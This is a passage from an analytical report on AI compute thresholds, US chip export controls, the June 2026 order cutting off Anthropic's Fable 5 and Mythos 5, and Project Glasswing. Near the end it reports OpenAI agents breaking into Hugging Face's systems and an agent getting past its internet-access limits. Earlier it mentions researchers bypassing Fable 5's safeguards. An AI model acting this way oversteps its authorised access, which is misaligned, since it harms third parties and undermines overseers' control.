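For this reason, Miotti expects the thresholds in his draft to fall. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on better training methods so that they don't have to keep lowering their own thresholds. If the research continued and the limit fell threefold each year to compensate, Sarvam-105B would exceed it within a year. After four years the ban would start at about 10^22, the level at which the drafts now only require permission. Scher and colleagues say that the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster would have to shrink just as quickly, until ordinary home computers became a concern.

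Whether regulators should raise or lower a threshold therefore depends on which danger they want to prevent. If they fear an ability that is dangerous no matter who has it, an Indian model needs the same tests as an American one released earlier. But if stronger models are already on sale everywhere, the Indian model may add little danger, and the tests may be mostly a burden on its developer. The model would add more danger if its safeguards were weak, or if its weights were open and people could remove the safeguards.

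California compromises by applying some duties to every developer above 10^26 operations and reserving the heavier ones for companies with high revenue. A latecomer with little revenue can therefore cross the compute threshold and face only the lighter duties. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A publicly funded programme like BharatGen might earn almost nothing and still train a very capable model.

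## Have chip export controls frozen the AI frontier in place?

American chip controls have kept China short of computing power since 2022, but they have not frozen the frontier. Chinese models have stayed within months of the American leaders, and several companies that now build very large models did not exist when the controls began. No third country has caught up with the United States and China, but most other countries have never needed a licence for the chips, so the controls account for little of the gap.

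If the frontier were frozen, companies and countries would keep their ranks, the gaps between them would not shrink, and no newcomers would join them. Gaps can be measured in test points or in the months a follower takes to match the leader's earlier score. A convenient cutoff for counting newcomers is 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the EU's main threshold, though a model can cross it and still be far behind the best. Companies and countries need separate answers because one American firm overtaking another does not bring Kenya closer to the frontier.

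### The first controls on China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports for the US Commerce Department, released its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation. A chip needed a licence if it was fast at both calculation and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, kept selling to China by making versions with slower connections, such as the H800.

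BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of connection speed. Mondaq notes that the new rules covered less capable chips and more countries. By late 2026, exporters needed licences for about 40 countries, including parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The controls have not fully cut Chinese companies off from advanced chips. Since 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence for these chips wherever their offices are, a rule BIS repeated in guidance on 31 May 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that the guidance followed questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained such chips through operations in countries like Malaysia. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could legally use restricted chips remotely, through data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere,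 as long as someone else owned the chips.

Smugglers also got chips past the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025. It had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in under a year, or about 6,400 chips at $25,000 each. A company could train a large model with that many, though the leading AI companies have far more.

### The three tiers of January 2025

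In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed chips for most of the world. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes in detail.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No cap |
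| 2 | Nearly everyone else, including India, Brazil, most of Africa, Poland, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states | About 50,000 H100s, or the equivalent, for each country through 2027, with exceptions |
| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

No developing country was in the first tier. Several poor countries were in the third, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is on the embargo list because of its wars.

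The cap for the second tier had several exceptions. A buyer could get up to 1,699 H100s, worth about $42 million, by notifying BIS, and these did not count towards the country's cap. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its country's cap, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* (2025). A company could also apply for a special status that would allow it up to 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027, if it met strict security requirements and cut its supply ties to China. American cloud companies could build in the second tier too, but they had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country.

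CSIS describes the aim as keeping second-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule placed at 10^26 FLOP. The cap alone would not have guaranteed that gap. At the rate of useful work assumed in the discussion of compute thresholds, a country's full allowance of 49,901 H100s could have reached 10^26 FLOP in about eight weeks, but only if the country gave all of them to one developer. The allowance would also have covered fewer chips as they became more powerful, because BIS measured it in calculating power. CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which were due out later in 2025.

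The national cap would soon have constrained India, which had about 3 gigawatts of data centres planned. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the chips allowed under the cap would have used only about 70 megawatts of that. American cloud companies could have filled some of the rest, which would have made India more dependent on them. Malaysia and Brazil had similarly large plans. The cap would have mattered much less to Ghana or Malawi, since buying enough chips to reach it would have cost about $1.25 billion.

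The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) condemned the rule as the start of a "two-tiered world order". Supporters could reply that most second-tier countries were never going to build frontier models. Barath Harithas, who wrote the CSIS paper, objects that being unlikely to win is different from hearing that "you are not allowed to try". He is right about the resentment, but resentment is different from lost progress. Malaysia stood to lose investment, whereas most of Africa would mainly have lost an option it could not yet afford.

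The official reasons for the rule were partly about safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical and biological weapons and could support cyberattacks. It also cited a law under which national security requires the United States to keep its lead in technology. Having both aims makes the rule hard to defend as a safety measure alone, and its first tier listed allies rather than countries that had shown they could handle AI safely.

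But the rule never came into operation. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce it. The rule therefore cannot have kept India or Brazil behind, except by deterring investors for four months. The caps are good evidence of what an American government was willing to do, but we cannot use them to judge what such caps achieve.

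### The rules now in force

Selling some chips to China has since become easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS now reviews licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case instead of presuming denial. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. BIS still presumes denial for Nvidia's newer, more powerful chips.

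The seller must show that the sale will not make American customers wait longer. It may send China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped for use in the United States, and an American laboratory must test a sample before each shipment. BIS says the conditions should ensure that the buyer's country has computing capabilities that "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This is unusually direct evidence that BIS wants China to have fewer advanced chips than America, whatever the Chinese buyer plans to do with them.

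The conditions give priority only to American buyers. If Nvidia cannot make enough H200s for everyone, a large Chinese order could lengthen the wait for buyers in Bengaluru or Lagos.

A second rule covers rented computing power. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give companies from China or other embargoed countries access above a set limit. That limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A developer with that many chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days but would need more than a year to reach 10^25. Chinese companies can therefore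 still rent enough computing power for a good deal of research, but not for a frontier model.

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and lets the Commerce Department add other countries. BIS says these five present a high risk of diversion to China. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) objects that the rule never explains why Brazil is on the list. It suggests the reason may be a large data centre planned at the port of Pecém by TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company.

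Buyers with an American parent company do not need the licence if the transactions appear in monthly reports to BIS. So a Brazilian bank that wants its own cluster has to apply for a licence, while Microsoft can install the same chips in São Paulo as long as the transactions are reported. As with the unequal rules in the toy model, the restriction burdens the follower more than the leader. There are no national caps this time, and BIS may approve most applications, so the loss could be small. But even a delay can matter because, as Harithas pointed out in 2025, the owner of a new data centre usually has loans to repay and cannot leave it empty while officials consider an application. The safe choice is to lease the building to an American cloud company.

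Brazil and China now face the same kind of case-by-case review for an H200. Brazil is better off when applying for stronger chips, because BIS doesn't presume that it will deny Brazil's applications.

### How far behind is China?

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In May, it estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The difference between these figures doesn't show that China is catching up, because some open-weight models are American or French and some Chinese models are closed. But neither figure suggests that China is unable to approach the frontier.

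The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in July 2026 that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The finding is useful because it comes from an outside tester and concerns an ability that governments fear. But it covers only two models, and a model that is good at finding software flaws may be poor at biology or long research projects.

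Scores taken at a single moment make the gap look larger. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into one index, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 in late September. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 on the same index for its own model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. The top score had been 53 on 7 September, so a single American release added five points to every follower's gap within weeks, and a Chinese release could reduce it as quickly.

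A lag can also stay the same in months while the gap in ability widens. If the leader gains 10 points a year, a follower four months behind trails by about 3 points. If the leader speeds up to 20 points a year, the same four-month lag becomes a gap of nearly 7 points. The wider gap would matter a great deal if the leader's advantage compounds.

All these measures compare released models, so they leave out whatever American companies are using internally, which could make the real lag longer. They also don't show how many people a developer can serve. A Chinese company might train an excellent model but lack the chips to run it for hundreds of millions of customers, or to try as many new ideas as its American rivals. A model trained partly on a stronger model's answers may also do better on standard tests than on unfamiliar work.

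Chinese developers say that a shortage of advanced chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on these chips, not money. A company may say this to win help from its government. But in December 2025, DeepSeek's engineers admitted that their V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less compute. Developers seldom publicize such a weakness, so the admission is fairly good evidence that the shortage was real.

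### Who else has arrived

The ranking of companies has changed a good deal. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, all began in 2023, after the first controls. Xiaomi, another newcomer, was known mainly for phones. The order at the top also changes. Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 7 September 2026, and Anthropic led alone by the end of the month.

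The set of countries at the frontier has changed very little. In Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, only France and perhaps Saudi Arabia join the United States and China. France is on the list because of Mistral, but the 2026 survey of middle powers still does not count France among the countries where developers build frontier models.

The French company Mistral has not reached the frontier, even though France has never faced the restrictions. France could import any chip Nvidia sold and was in the first tier of the Diffusion Rule. It also has excellent engineers, a rich home market and investors willing to put billions of dollars into Mistral. Germany, Japan and South Korea could buy chips just as freely and have not reached the frontier either. Open access to chips has not been enough for these countries, so it would probably not have been enough for Brazil or Nigeria.

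One weakness of this comparison is that the German and Japanese governments may have made less effort because they trusted America to keep selling them its models. A country that feared being cut off might have tried harder, but that would have taken money, and few of the countries with reason to worry have as much as Germany.

The controls have mattered more in the Gulf, where money and energy are plentiful. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have needed licences since 2023, and the Emirates spent months negotiating over deals such as Microsoft's partnership with the Emirati company G42. Even so, the Emirati developer of Falcon 180B trained the model on chips rented from Amazon. Harithas thought some buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia might benefit from the Diffusion Rule, since it would have let them buy small quantities without the licence they already needed.

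### Where the data centres are

AI data centres are as concentrated as AI models. Only 32 countries have specialised AI data centres, and Africa and Latin America together have about 3 percent of computing capacity. New construction looks no more even. About three-quarters of the 23 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds being built in September 2025 were in the United States, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026).

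*The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a different count by researchers led by Vili Lehdonvirta, who found public cloud data centres in 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. The researchers call countries with chips suitable for training the "Compute North" and those with chips suited only to running models the "Compute South". Countries with neither are a "Compute Desert". They counted 49 cloud regions with AI chips in the United States and China and 52 in the rest of the world.

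That nearly even split is misleading, because a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. When Epoch AI measured the performance of large AI clusters instead, the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China about 15 percent, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else. Epoch's data covers only some of the world's clusters, but there is little reason to think it omits enough large ones in Africa to change these shares much.

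A map of data centres also doesn't show who uses them. CSIS cites projections that Malaysia's capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was expected to rent 628 megawatts of it, enough for more than 400,000 H100s if all of it powered AI chips. Malaysia would gain rent and some jobs, but the models would be Chinese. These projections help explain why Washington turned its attention to renting. However, the new rule makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or videos, which may cover some of what ByteDance does there.

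For most poor countries, shortages of money, electricity and trained staff are a much more immediate obstacle to AI than American export licences. Brookings reports that across 15 African countries, only 9 percent of people aged 15 to 24 have basic computer skills. The International Monetary Fund scores countries' readiness for AI from 0 to 1. Low-income countries average 0.32, compared with 0.68 for advanced economies. The index is a rough guide, since it combines infrastructure with laws and training. Even if BIS abolished every chip control, a university in Malawi would still need money to buy chips and power to run them.

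### What would have happened without the controls?

Nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls, and there is hardly any earlier period for comparison, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the month after the first controls. The rules were also loose at the start and have changed several times. DeepSeek trained its models on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so its success in early 2025 is poor evidence that Chinese developers can do without American hardware.

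The best evidence that the controls slowed China is the shortage of chips. CSIS cites a forecast that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would have 14.3 million AI chips in use in the United States. The American chips were also much faster, since Huawei's 910B did at most 400 trillion operations a second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best. Of 263 models whose hardware Epoch knew, only two used Ascend chips.

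Some of that gap would exist without export controls. American companies have attracted far more private investment than Chinese ones, so they would probably have bought more chips anyway. But companies as rich as Alibaba and ByteDance are unlikely to have chosen to own so few of the best chips.

Sceptics point out that the chip shortage has had little visible effect on the models. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* observes that DeepSeek released its R1 model one week after the Diffusion Rule and argues that the model "dramatically lowered the barrier to AI diffusion globally". *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that export controls alone cannot prevent very capable models from emerging. That is true, but controls can still delay such models. A lag of four to seven months would be a large effect if China would otherwise have drawn level in 2025, but no effect if China would have been that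 far behind anyway. Neither work estimates what the lag would have been without the controls, and nor does CSIS.

Chinese developers stay close to the frontier with much less compute, perhaps because they use their chips more efficiently or learn from American papers and models. They may also have had more chips than the official figures suggest, through renting and smuggling. If renting was the main reason, the new rule should widen the gap over the next year or two. Efficiency would help China less than it seems, because DeepSeek published many of its methods and American companies can use them on far larger clusters.

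The controls may also have helped China build its own chip industry. List wanted tariffs to give German factories a secure home market. American export controls did something similar for Huawei by removing its strongest competitor from China, at no cost to the Chinese treasury. Beijing has since added to this protection by discouraging companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington would allow. But China was already trying to make its own advanced chips before 2022. CSIS traces the push for self-sufficiency to the American sanctions on Huawei and ZTE that culminated in 2019, so we cannot credit all of Huawei's later progress to the AI chip controls.

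The controls could have both effects, one after the other. In the toy model, the follower starts 40 points behind and catches up in 20 years if nobody interferes. If a chip control cuts its yearly gain from 12 points to 8 for five years, the gap grows to 50. A stronger chip industry of its own might then raise the gain to 14, in which case the follower would close 4 points a year and catch up after 17.5 years in all, sooner than without the control. If the gain rose only to 13, catching up would take almost 22 years. Which case is closer to China's future depends mostly on how good Chinese chips become, and there is little evidence on that.

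Other latecomers can adapt Chinese open-weight models, so the controls' effect on China may matter more to them than the licences they need themselves. The shortage of chips may have encouraged Chinese companies to release these models, because a developer that cannot serve the whole world from its own data centres can still win users by giving its model away. CSIS expected American restrictions to make Chinese open models more attractive in this way. But if the controls slowed Chinese AI development, these models are weaker than they would have been, which leaves everyone who builds on them slightly worse off.

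## What happened when access to the models themselves was restricted?

In June 2026, the United States put export controls on two finished AI models, and people everywhere lost access to them for almost three weeks. AI companies had already limited who could use their most dangerous models, mostly based on what the model could do and what people wanted it for, but the June order barred people because they were foreign.

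### From 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Fable 5 was available to everyone and Mythos 5 to partners the company had already vetted. Both are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 has fewer so that security teams can use it to find flaws in their own software.

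Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

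Amazon researchers had discovered a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government worried that it might help attackers find and exploit software flaws. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were accurate, the order denied foreigners very little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

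On 26 June, the department made an exception to the order for Mythos 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the exception covered "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exception therefore allowed a Kenyan engineer at one of these organisations to use the model, but not a power company in Kenya.

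The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In a letter seen by Reuters and quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report any malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and computing power for testing.

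Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still talking to the US government about access for its foreign partners.

### Ability, use and nationality

Fable 5's own safeguards, for example, limit access by capability and use. Smaller AI systems screen each request, and the older model Opus 4.8 answers any that look like potentially harmful cybersecurity tasks. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new screening system that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. This may annoy programmers, but it affects those in Lagos and Seattle equally.

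The June order cited a rule meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, yet it required a licence for every foreigner in the world. Mondaq calls this unprecedented. Nationality is somewhat relevant to the danger, because a hostile government can direct its own citizens and companies. But the order applied the same licence requirement to a Canadian hospital as to a Russian intelligence agency, and on paper it did not stop American criminals from using Fable 5.

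The United States had planned a narrower control of this kind in January 2025. Besides rationing chips, the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the government would normally have refused the licence except for exports to a list of favoured destinations. Because this control applied to the weights, a ministry in Dhaka could still have used such a model over the internet, whereas the June order stopped foreigners from using the models at all.

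Under several of the limits in 2026, a company or government chose who could have access. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and released it first to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive testing but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". American companies outside the group also had to wait. In September, OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber abilities of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers.

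| Restriction | Who could use the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | Organisations that Anthropic selected | Capability and selection |
| Fable 5's safeguards | Everyone, apart from blocked requests | Capability and use |
| Order of 12 June | Americans on paper, nobody in practice | Nationality |
| Mythos 5 exception of 26 June | Selected American organisations and their staff | The organisation's country, and selection |
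| Delayed launch of GPT-5.6 | A small group known to the US government | Selection |
| Full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra | A small group of testers | Capability and selection |
| China's possible limits | Mainly users in China | Location, if China adopts them |

Selection can exclude most of the world without mentioning nationality, so it matters who gets chosen and why.

### Who got into Project Glasswing

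Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 because it considered an earlier model, Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the first members. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that British banks were due to get access within weeks.

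On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was extending Mythos access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It did not name the organisations, but the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* names 14 of the countries, citing a person familiar with the matter. India is the only developing country among them. The others are Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. We don't know which Indian organisations received access, or whether any organisations in unnamed developing countries did.

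Twelve of the 14 countries, all but India and Switzerland, were also in the first tier of the Diffusion Rule, which had no cap on chips. The overlap doesn't prove that Anthropic chose members by nationality, because the same countries are home to many of the companies whose software the rest of the world uses. But Anthropic did consult the US government before it expanded the programme.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, and it treats an American bank and a Brazilian one alike. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a bank that serves only Barbadians could never come close to 100 million, even though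 an attack on it could be a national disaster.

Countries outside the programme still benefit when its members fix widely used software. Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. If Microsoft repairs one in Windows, a ministry in Malawi can install the update without access to Mythos. But nobody in the programme is likely to check a payroll system that the ministry bought from a local company.

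Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and that it planned to expand the programme much further. It also expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The ministry in Malawi could therefore face attackers with such a model before it has one to defend itself.

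### The effects abroad

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but it switched the model off after only three days. Few businesses can have come to depend on it so quickly. The most exposed were those whose software moved to the newest model automatically, a danger that Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out. Most others could presumably go back to the model they had used the week before.

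Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its legal powers. The Commerce Department had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

India raised the matter with American officials at a summit of the American-led group Pax Silica. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, said on 25 June that the Americans had given an assurance that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". Both Anthropic models were still unavailable in India that day.

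The assurance Krishnan described to Seth is weaker than it first sounds. American officials seem to have said it in a meeting, and Krishnan said only that he thought it was an assurance. The words "once it is provided" would also allow Washington to withhold a new model from India from the start. Krishnan added that the Americans were considering a review of some models before release, which is when they would be most likely to withhold one.

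Thomas Vallianeth, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, told Business Standard that access to models had become a "supply-chain risk". He advised companies to buy models from more than one region, run open-weight models on their own servers, and write contracts that account for political disruption. An editorial in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, argued that decisions made abroad should not be able to disrupt AI in India's hospitals, schools, government or defence, though it acknowledged that freely available models can handle ordinary business tasks.

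It is harder to show that the cut-off led to new spending on domestic models. India's public pool of chips and its support for companies like Sarvam began before June, so they cannot be a response to it. Companies that follow Vallianeth's advice may spend more on servers and open-weight models. This would protect them from another cut-off but would not bring India much closer to the frontier.

Buying from more than one region would also help less if China followed the American example. Reuters reported, according to Business Standard, that Chinese authorities had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The talks concerned unreleased models, and the authorities had not made a decision or set a timetable. Users abroad could keep open weights they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind the models that China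 kept at home.

### The November rule

The November rule on rented computing power, which depends on where a company has its headquarters, also affects models. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it can require a licence when a data centre abroad trains or supplies models for companies from China or embargoed countries. These could include companies from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, though few of them are likely to need enough computing power to reach the rule's limit.

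Data centres that already provide such access above the limit must get licences by mid-February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The rule also abolished the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system.

### Leverage or a brief security measure?

Critics can say the June cutoff proved that a supplier can use dependence as leverage. The government cut off every foreign user on the day it sent its letter, without publishing the standard it was applying or giving those users a chance to object. It then negotiated the models' return with Anthropic alone. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the talks were meant to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The settlement covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a similar order could follow for any future model, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*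 points out.

On the other reading, this was a clumsy response to a security scare, and it ended once Anthropic strengthened the safeguards. The outage lasted 19 days, older models remained on sale everywhere, and Americans lost access too. Even Krishnan, who had complained about the "kill switch", thought the Americans were mainly concerned with how people might use the models.

The evidence fits security better than leverage as the government's motive. A government using leverage wants something in return, and the terms Reuters quotes from Lutnick's letter include no demands on any foreign government. But security alone does not easily explain why officials barred Canadians and New Zealanders, whose governments share intelligence with the United States.

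Still, the episode gave Washington leverage, even if nobody intended it. An American promise not to cut off AI models was worth little before anyone had seen a cutoff happen. By 25 June India wanted such a promise, and it got one at the Pax Silica summit. Countries outside the group have reason to want the same promise, and Washington could ask for something in exchange.

A fairer American procedure would not fully solve this problem. Anthropic wants Congress to give the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the officials in charge would answer to American voters and courts. Mia Mottley of Barbados also thinks a government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, but she presumably did not mean that the US government should decide when Barbados has an emergency.

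The June order did little to slow any country's own AI development. It took away no chips or weights that had already been downloaded, and developers lost the chance to learn from Fable 5 for less than three weeks. But it showed that a country relying on foreign models can lose them overnight for reasons it has no chance to dispute, which supports the part of the objection about control over one's own affairs.

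Foreign users may have been lucky that Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans. Everyone lost Fable 5, so its American customers also wanted it back. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals so that they can comply with any future order. If AI companies learn to do this reliably, the next order could cut off only foreigners, who would then have fewer allies in Washington to help reverse it.

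## How do defenders of frontier restrictions answer the objection?

The American order of June 2026 is hard to defend, but most supporters of frontier restrictions want something different, such as safety tests, waiting periods or limits on training. They give four main answers to the ladder-pulling objection: that the danger would hurt poorer countries most, that the rules hold back the leaders first, that poorer countries gain more from using AI than from training frontier models, and that a company can be right about a danger even if it profits from the remedy. No single answer deals with all three of the objection's claims, which concern intent, effect and procedure.

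### The danger crosses borders

African researchers have made some of the best arguments that poorer countries should worry about frontier AI. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Nairobi. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues consider future systems that could do economically valuable thinking at least as well as people. They argue that such systems, though built elsewhere, would do the most harm in countries with weak state institutions, frequent armed conflict and economies built on cheap labour.

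Their paper, written for the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes six dangers. Companies in rich countries could automate the office work they now send abroad and, with better robots, factory work too. Wars could become more destructive, repressive governments could last longer, and manipulation could become much more effective. Dominant cultures could further displace those of poorer countries. Developers also don't yet know how to make sure the most advanced systems act on good values, and a failure could kill many people or even everyone.

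Safety rules would help with some of these dangers much more than others. Safety tests might catch a model that resists its operators or helps people make weapons, but they wouldn't stop a company from replacing a call centre in Manila with a model that works perfectly. Slowing frontier development would give the Philippines more time to adjust without changing who owns the model. The paper therefore supports paying attention to frontier AI more strongly than it supports accepting any particular threshold.

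Wiaterek and colleagues cite Costa Rica to show what a digital attack can do to a small state. In 2022, criminals used ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, against more than 20 of the country's government agencies. The government declared a national emergency, and the attack cost about 2.4 percent of annual GDP. Better AI could make such attacks more frequent and severe. Wiaterek and colleagues also credit good security with the success of Kenya's mobile payment service, M-PESA, because people trusted it with their money.

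Both examples mainly show the value of good domestic security. A frontier restriction would help Costa Rica if it kept stronger tools from attackers, but it could do harm if it also kept them from the country's own defenders. Project Glasswing, which gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview to selected organisations, had this problem.

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), an earlier ILINA paper, argues that poorer countries could help cause a catastrophe or prevent one. Data centres in countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could train a dangerous system. Workers there may rate the answers used to shape a model's behaviour, and local developers could make an open-weight model riskier. Developing countries have also influenced many international rules.

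If the danger could start in São Paulo as well as San Francisco, there is good reason for a rule to bind Brazilian developers. Brazil would also have some bargaining power, because the rule would fail without its cooperation. But defenders who argue this way cannot also reassure Brazil that the rule applies only to the leaders.

Abungu and colleagues also ask what would happen if Global South countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. They compare this with climate negotiations, where the belief that a low-carbon economy would slow growth affected what countries agreed to. The ladder-pulling objection could weaken an AI treaty in the same way, whether or not it is correct.

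However, a country that needs protection hasn't necessarily consented to the terms. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* notes that Washington, Brussels and Beijing are writing most governance frameworks, and argues that developing countries need influence over the rules even if they get enough computing power. The more Costa Rica stands to lose from AI, the stronger its claim to a vote. Like the non-nuclear members of the NPT, it could benefit from a limit and still have a fair complaint about how others designed it. The danger of AI therefore answers part of the claim about effect, because it gives poorer countries a reason to accept some loss. It doesn't answer the claim about intent, and it strengthens the claim about procedure.

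### The rules bind the leaders first

Defenders can point out that a uniform cap stops the leaders first, and that hardly any latecomer has trained a model above the main thresholds now in law. They can also cite the leading companies' actions in 2026.

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in new safeguards.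 Anthropic later delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

These pauses show that the leading companies can stop some of their work and will accept some cost to do so. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this and replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force a company's decision.

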